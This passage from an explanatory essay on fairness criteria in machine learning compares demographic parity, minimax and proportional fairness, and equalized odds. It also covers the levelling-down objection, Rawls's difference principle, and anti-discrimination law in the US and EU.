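Suppose a clinic screens two groups of 10,000 people for a cancer that 200 people in group A and 100 in group B have. A perfect test would flag 2% of group A and 1% of group B. To satisfy demographic parity, the clinic would have to miss 100 cases in group A, flag 100 healthy people in group B, or do some of each, and neither group would be better off. The minimax rule would keep the perfect test.

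Jobs are different because error rates do not show who gets hired. A person hired by mistake still earns a salary, and an applicant correctly rejected still goes without one. An employer could make no errors about either group and still hire mostly from one of them. Someone who thinks good jobs should reach every group therefore has a reason to look at selection rates even when the predictions are accurate.

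It also matters whether one person's gain is another's loss. An employer with ten vacancies can hire more people from group B only by hiring fewer from group A. But as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* points out, a clinic does not have to miss more cancers in men to find more in women.

Many decisions, such as a hospital's choice of which patients see a specialist, both rely on predictions that can be good or bad and allocate something scarce.

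### Maximising the smallest benefit

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) applies the idea behind minimax fairness to scarce resources by making the smallest group benefit as large as possible. A group's benefit is the share of its members who both receive the resource and have a positive outcome, such as patients who get an appointment and turn out to be ill.

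A rule that only puts the worst-placed group first provably makes the groups' benefits equal if there is enough of the resource for less than half of the population, every group could benefit from more of it, and the allocation can treat groups separately. If one group had a larger benefit than another, the organisers could raise the minimum by moving a few places to the group with the smallest benefit.

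The condition differs from demographic parity. Suppose a programme has 120 places for pupils from two schools with 500 pupils each, and 200 pupils at each school would succeed. School A's records identify 250 pupils who each have an 80% chance of success, while the other 250 have no chance. School B's records don't help predict which pupils would succeed, so every pupil there has a 40% chance.

| Aim | Places for A | Places for B | Successes in A | Successes in B |
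|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes overall | 120 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Largest minimum benefit | 40 | 80 | 32 | 32 |

The school with the less informative records gets twice as many places under the last rule. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that if a predictor identifies more people with high chances in one group than in another, their rule gives the first group a selection rate no higher than the second's. Equal opportunity would also produce the last row, because the two schools have the same base rate. If the base rates differed, equal opportunity would give more places to the school with the higher one.

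The rule can greatly reduce total successes. If each pupil at school B had only a 4% chance of success, the rule would give that school about 114 places, and the total would fall from 96 to about 9. Bachmat and Livni Navon therefore also study proportional fairness, which for groups of equal size maximises the product of the groups' benefits. With two such groups and a well-calibrated predictor, proportional fairness achieves at least half of the largest possible total. In both versions of the example, it gives each school 60 places, as parity does.

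Part of the dispute between demographic parity and minimax fairness is about which quantity to protect, and that choice can matter more than whether to equalise the quantity or put the worst-placed group first. The earlier lender, which could predict repayment perfectly but had money for only 300 loans, gave group B 12 loans when it minimised the worst-group error rate. If it instead maximised successful loans per member in the group with the lowest rate, it would give group B 60, the same number as under demographic parity. Both rules put the worst-placed group first, so the difference comes from the quantity each one measures.

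### Assumptions about the world behind the data

People can also agree about what to protect and still disagree about the facts. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate what a decision-maker can observe from the construct, the quality that really matters for the decision. In criminal sentencing, the construct might be whether a person will commit another crime, while the records show only whether the police caught them. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions, or worldviews, about how the construct relates to the records:

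- "We're all equal": the construct has the same distribution in every group, so any recorded difference between groups comes from how people produced the records.
- "What you see is what you get": the records accurately reflect the construct.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use these worldviews to explain why people who agree on what discrimination is choose different criteria. They start from disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in the construct. In their account, a worldview supports a criterion if the criterion always prevents disparity amplification and never rules out a perfectly accurate model.

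The assumption "we're all equal" supports demographic parity. If the groups do not differ in the construct, a perfect model would select them at equal rates, so any gap in selection rates is an amplification. The assumption "what you see is what you get" supports equalized odds, under which the gap in selection rates cannot exceed the gap in base rates, by the equation given earlier.

Each criterion can fail under the other worldview. If the groups really differ in the construct, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that parity forces the lender to make errors. If the groups are alike but the records are wrong, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds on the records and still select one group more often.

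Yeom and Tschantz do not analyse the minimax rule, but that rule depends on accurate records in the same way, as the examples with wrong labels showed.

Choosing the right worldview does not guarantee a good classifier. Suppose half of each group is qualified. A classifier that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B selects half of each, so it satisfies demographic parity. A classifier that selects everyone in group A and nobody in group B is wrong about half of each group, so it satisfies risk parity. Yeom and Tschantz use examples like these to show that a gap in selection rates and a gap in error rates are separate problems.

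They also doubt that either worldview is exactly true in practice, and propose a compromise that assumes a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The classifier's gap in selection rates may be at most α times the recorded gap. If the recorded base rates are 60% and 30% and the lender assumes α is one third, its selection rates may differ by up to 10 points. If the true fraction is two thirds, that limit is too strict, and the average of the two groups' accuracies can be at most 95%.

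The lender cannot determine α from its records, as the example with missing repayers showed. Evidence about α has to come from other sources, such as research on how often the police arrest people of different races for the same crime. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat a failed fairness test as a reason to investigate, and they decline to offer an algorithm that removes the gap.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that nobody can know the construct, so anyone who argues from it can reach whatever conclusion they assumed. They add that a lender may care about default itself rather than an abstract quality such as creditworthiness, and that the remedy for a poor measure is a better one. Their first objection is a good reason to reject unsupported claims that two groups are alike, but it applies equally to unsupported claims that the records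 are accurate. Researchers can also sometimes measure how much a record differs from what it stands for, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the cost of patients' care with how ill the patients were.

Poe and El Mestari say that a fairness constraint improves accuracy on unrepresentative data only "by happenstance". Blum and Stangl's theorem is a counterexample, since it gives conditions under which equal opportunity reliably recovers the best classifier. But those conditions include assumptions about the true population, so one still has to choose a worldview.

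### Parity as a remedy for past injustice

Some people favour parity even where the recorded differences are real. If fewer people in group B can repay because earlier generations earned low wages, refusing them loans more often may leave their children with less too. On this view, equal selection rates help to undo the injustice, whether or not they make the predictions more accurate.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) makes the idea precise by defining a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which group membership has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. In the paper's credit example, group membership affects how much people owe and borrow, and both affect the risk of default. The method estimates what each applicant's debts and loan would have been if group membership had not affected them, then trains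 on the adjusted data. The adjustment does not remove the effect of age.

Base rates are equal in the imagined world, so the usual conflicts between fairness criteria disappear. A predictor trained there satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, and people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. Leininger and colleagues justify the equal base rates by assuming that real-world differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. In simulations and on American mortgage records, they found that fairness and predictive performance no longer conflicted after they adjusted the data. The adjusted data describe people as they would have been in the imagined world, so the mortgage results do not show that more of the real borrowers would repay.

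This limits what parity can do for borrowers, who have to repay a loan from their current income. The case for parity as a remedy is stronger for grants or training places.

Parity also does not direct help to the people whom the injustice harmed most. A lender that has to approve more people from group B will choose those most likely to repay, who are probably the least disadvantaged members of the group. If loans are scarce, borderline applicants from group A will lose them, and some of those applicants may have had few advantages themselves.

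Defenders of equalising decisions can answer that some loss to the advantaged group is unavoidable when that group has more than its share of a scarce resource. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* gives the example of college sports, where colleges have historically spent much more on prestigious men's teams than on equivalent women's teams. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at the higher level, so some of the money for improving women's teams has to come from the men's budget.

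Poe and El Mestari argue that machine learning is least useful where the demand for parity is greatest, because a simple quota could achieve the same result. They overlook the choice of whom to select within each group. In the earlier example with base rates of 60% and 30%, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly and approved 60% of each group was wrong about 6% of applicants. A lottery with the same selection rates would be wrong about 49%. Poe and El Mestari are more persuasive when they demand that researchers state what accuracy they are giving up, particularly when parity is meant to correct an injustice rather than an error in the data.

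### The levelling-down objection

If equality is good in itself, it should be good however it comes about. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) thought this was a serious problem for many egalitarians. He considers a disaster in which the better-off lose all their extra resources and nobody else gains anything. Anyone who believes that inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster made things better in one way. They must also say that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

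Most egalitarians reply that they value people's welfare as well as equality, so they would never think such a change better overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a moral theory also has to be plausible about which facts can make an outcome better. If blinding people is not an improvement in any way, a theory that implies it is better in one way is implausible, even if the theory also implies that it is worse overall.

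Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the implication that Parfit finds implausible. He argues that the objection depends on a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Many people reject this principle in other cases. A world in which the wicked live better than saints seems worse in one respect than one in which they get what they deserve, even if the saints are equally well off in both. Temkin therefore thinks that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than one in which everyone is, because it is unfair. He does not conclude that we should blind anyone, since he thinks equality is not all that matters.

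Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by basing equality on what people who distribute goods owe to others, rather than on the value of equal outcomes. Parfit notes that on such a view the worse-off may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be lowered to theirs. This view suits lenders and hospitals because they distribute goods. It would require them to improve a badly served group's position where they can, but would give them no reason to make more mistakes about everyone else.

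*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* argues that researchers have adopted "strict egalitarianism by default", mostly without intending to, because they measure fairness only by the gap between groups. It describes a hypothetical screening system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developers first reclassify as high risk the Black patients whose low-risk scores are least certain, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once going further would reduce accuracy unacceptably, they close the remaining gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. This second change does not help Black patients, and it leaves some white patients without follow-up care. If the developers report only the gap, readers cannot tell which change reduced it.

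Levelling down can also harm the people equality was supposed to help. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents were then equally unable to use the pools, but the city had shown that it preferred closing them to integrating them.

The paper allows for exceptions, such as a temporary loss for everyone that can put pressure on an institution to change. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. But the paper concludes that machine learning researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify such a loss. It recommends instead setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of cancers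 that a system must find.

The objection applies most directly to risk parity, which a lender can always reach by making extra mistakes. Whether it applies to demographic parity depends on how the lender closes the gap. The lender in the first table would be levelling down if it cut group A's selection rate from 69% to 40% and did nothing for group B. It would not be levelling down if it had a fixed number of loans and moved some from group A to group B, because group B would get more loans. The objection also applies in part to plain minimax fairness, which is why Martinez and colleagues add the efficiency requirement.

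Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, which they would find just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, the priority a person gets depends on how badly off they are, not on how they compare with others. The view avoids the Levelling Down Objection because it doesn't count harming the better-off as an improvement in any respect when nobody benefits.

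However, the Priority View does not support a strict minimax rule, because Parfit allows a large enough benefit to better-off people to outweigh a small benefit to the worse-off. In the earlier example with a noisy group, the minimax rule led to 160 more mistakes about group A and two fewer about group B. Someone who gives group B only moderate priority would reject that trade-off. Giving extra weight to the worse-served group's risk, or setting a ceiling slightly above the lowest possible worst-group risk, is closer to Parfit's view.

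### Rawls and the worst-off group

The best-known philosophical precedent for minimax fairness is the difference principle that John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Roughly, it permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Temkin notes that one version also permits some gains to better-off people that don't help the worst-off. Minimax Pareto fairness is similar, since it minimises the worst-group risk and then accepts any improvement for other groups that harms nobody.

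The resemblance does not show that Rawls would have endorsed minimax error. He was writing about how a society's basic institutions distribute goods such as income, wealth and opportunity. In a passage that Temkin quotes, his measure is the long-term expectations of "the least fortunate group in society". An error rate describes one classifier, and the group with the highest error rate may be quite fortunate.

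In the Adult census data, a minimax rule would prioritise better predictions for men, although they were almost three times as likely as women to have a high income. If the predictions decided who received a valuable opportunity, a follower of Rawls would probably be more concerned about women. Rawls also gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so under his theory, hiring is not simply a matter of maximising the position of the worst-off.

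A defender of minimax fairness can keep part of Rawls's reasoning without relying on his authority. Patients who did not know which group they would belong to might want a hospital to keep the highest error rate of any group low. But if they were equally likely to be anyone, they could minimise their own chance of a wrong diagnosis by choosing the lowest average error, which is the aim of ordinary training. The defender therefore needs a further reason to give the worst-served group so much extra weight. That reason is stronger in medicine, where a wrong decision can be fatal, than in film recommendation.

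### Selection rates and errors in the law

American disparate impact law covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline for employers, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Yeom and Tschantz describe the rule as a relaxed form of demographic parity.

An employer can defend a practice with a low ratio as a business necessity. Yeom and Tschantz suggest that where accuracy counts as a necessity, criteria that use the true outcome, such as equalized odds, may be closer to the law than parity is. Pursuing parity can also break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores.

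In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. The order did not repeal the explicit disparate impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers kept their own right to sue.

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This resembles comparing selection rates and then testing whether a difference is justified, but the directive sets no fixed ratio. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* reports that American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy, but that its status is more complicated under EU law because EU law gives more weight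 to people's actual opportunities.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring developers to measure group risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, tell users how well the system performs for particular groups, but they do not have to minimise the largest group risk.

Poe and El Mestari suggest that the law may treat methods for enforcing parity as positive action, the EU term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group, rather than as a remedy for indirect discrimination. A lender that set a lower threshold for one ethnic group would then have to show that the law allows this in its case, even if the resulting selection rates were equal.
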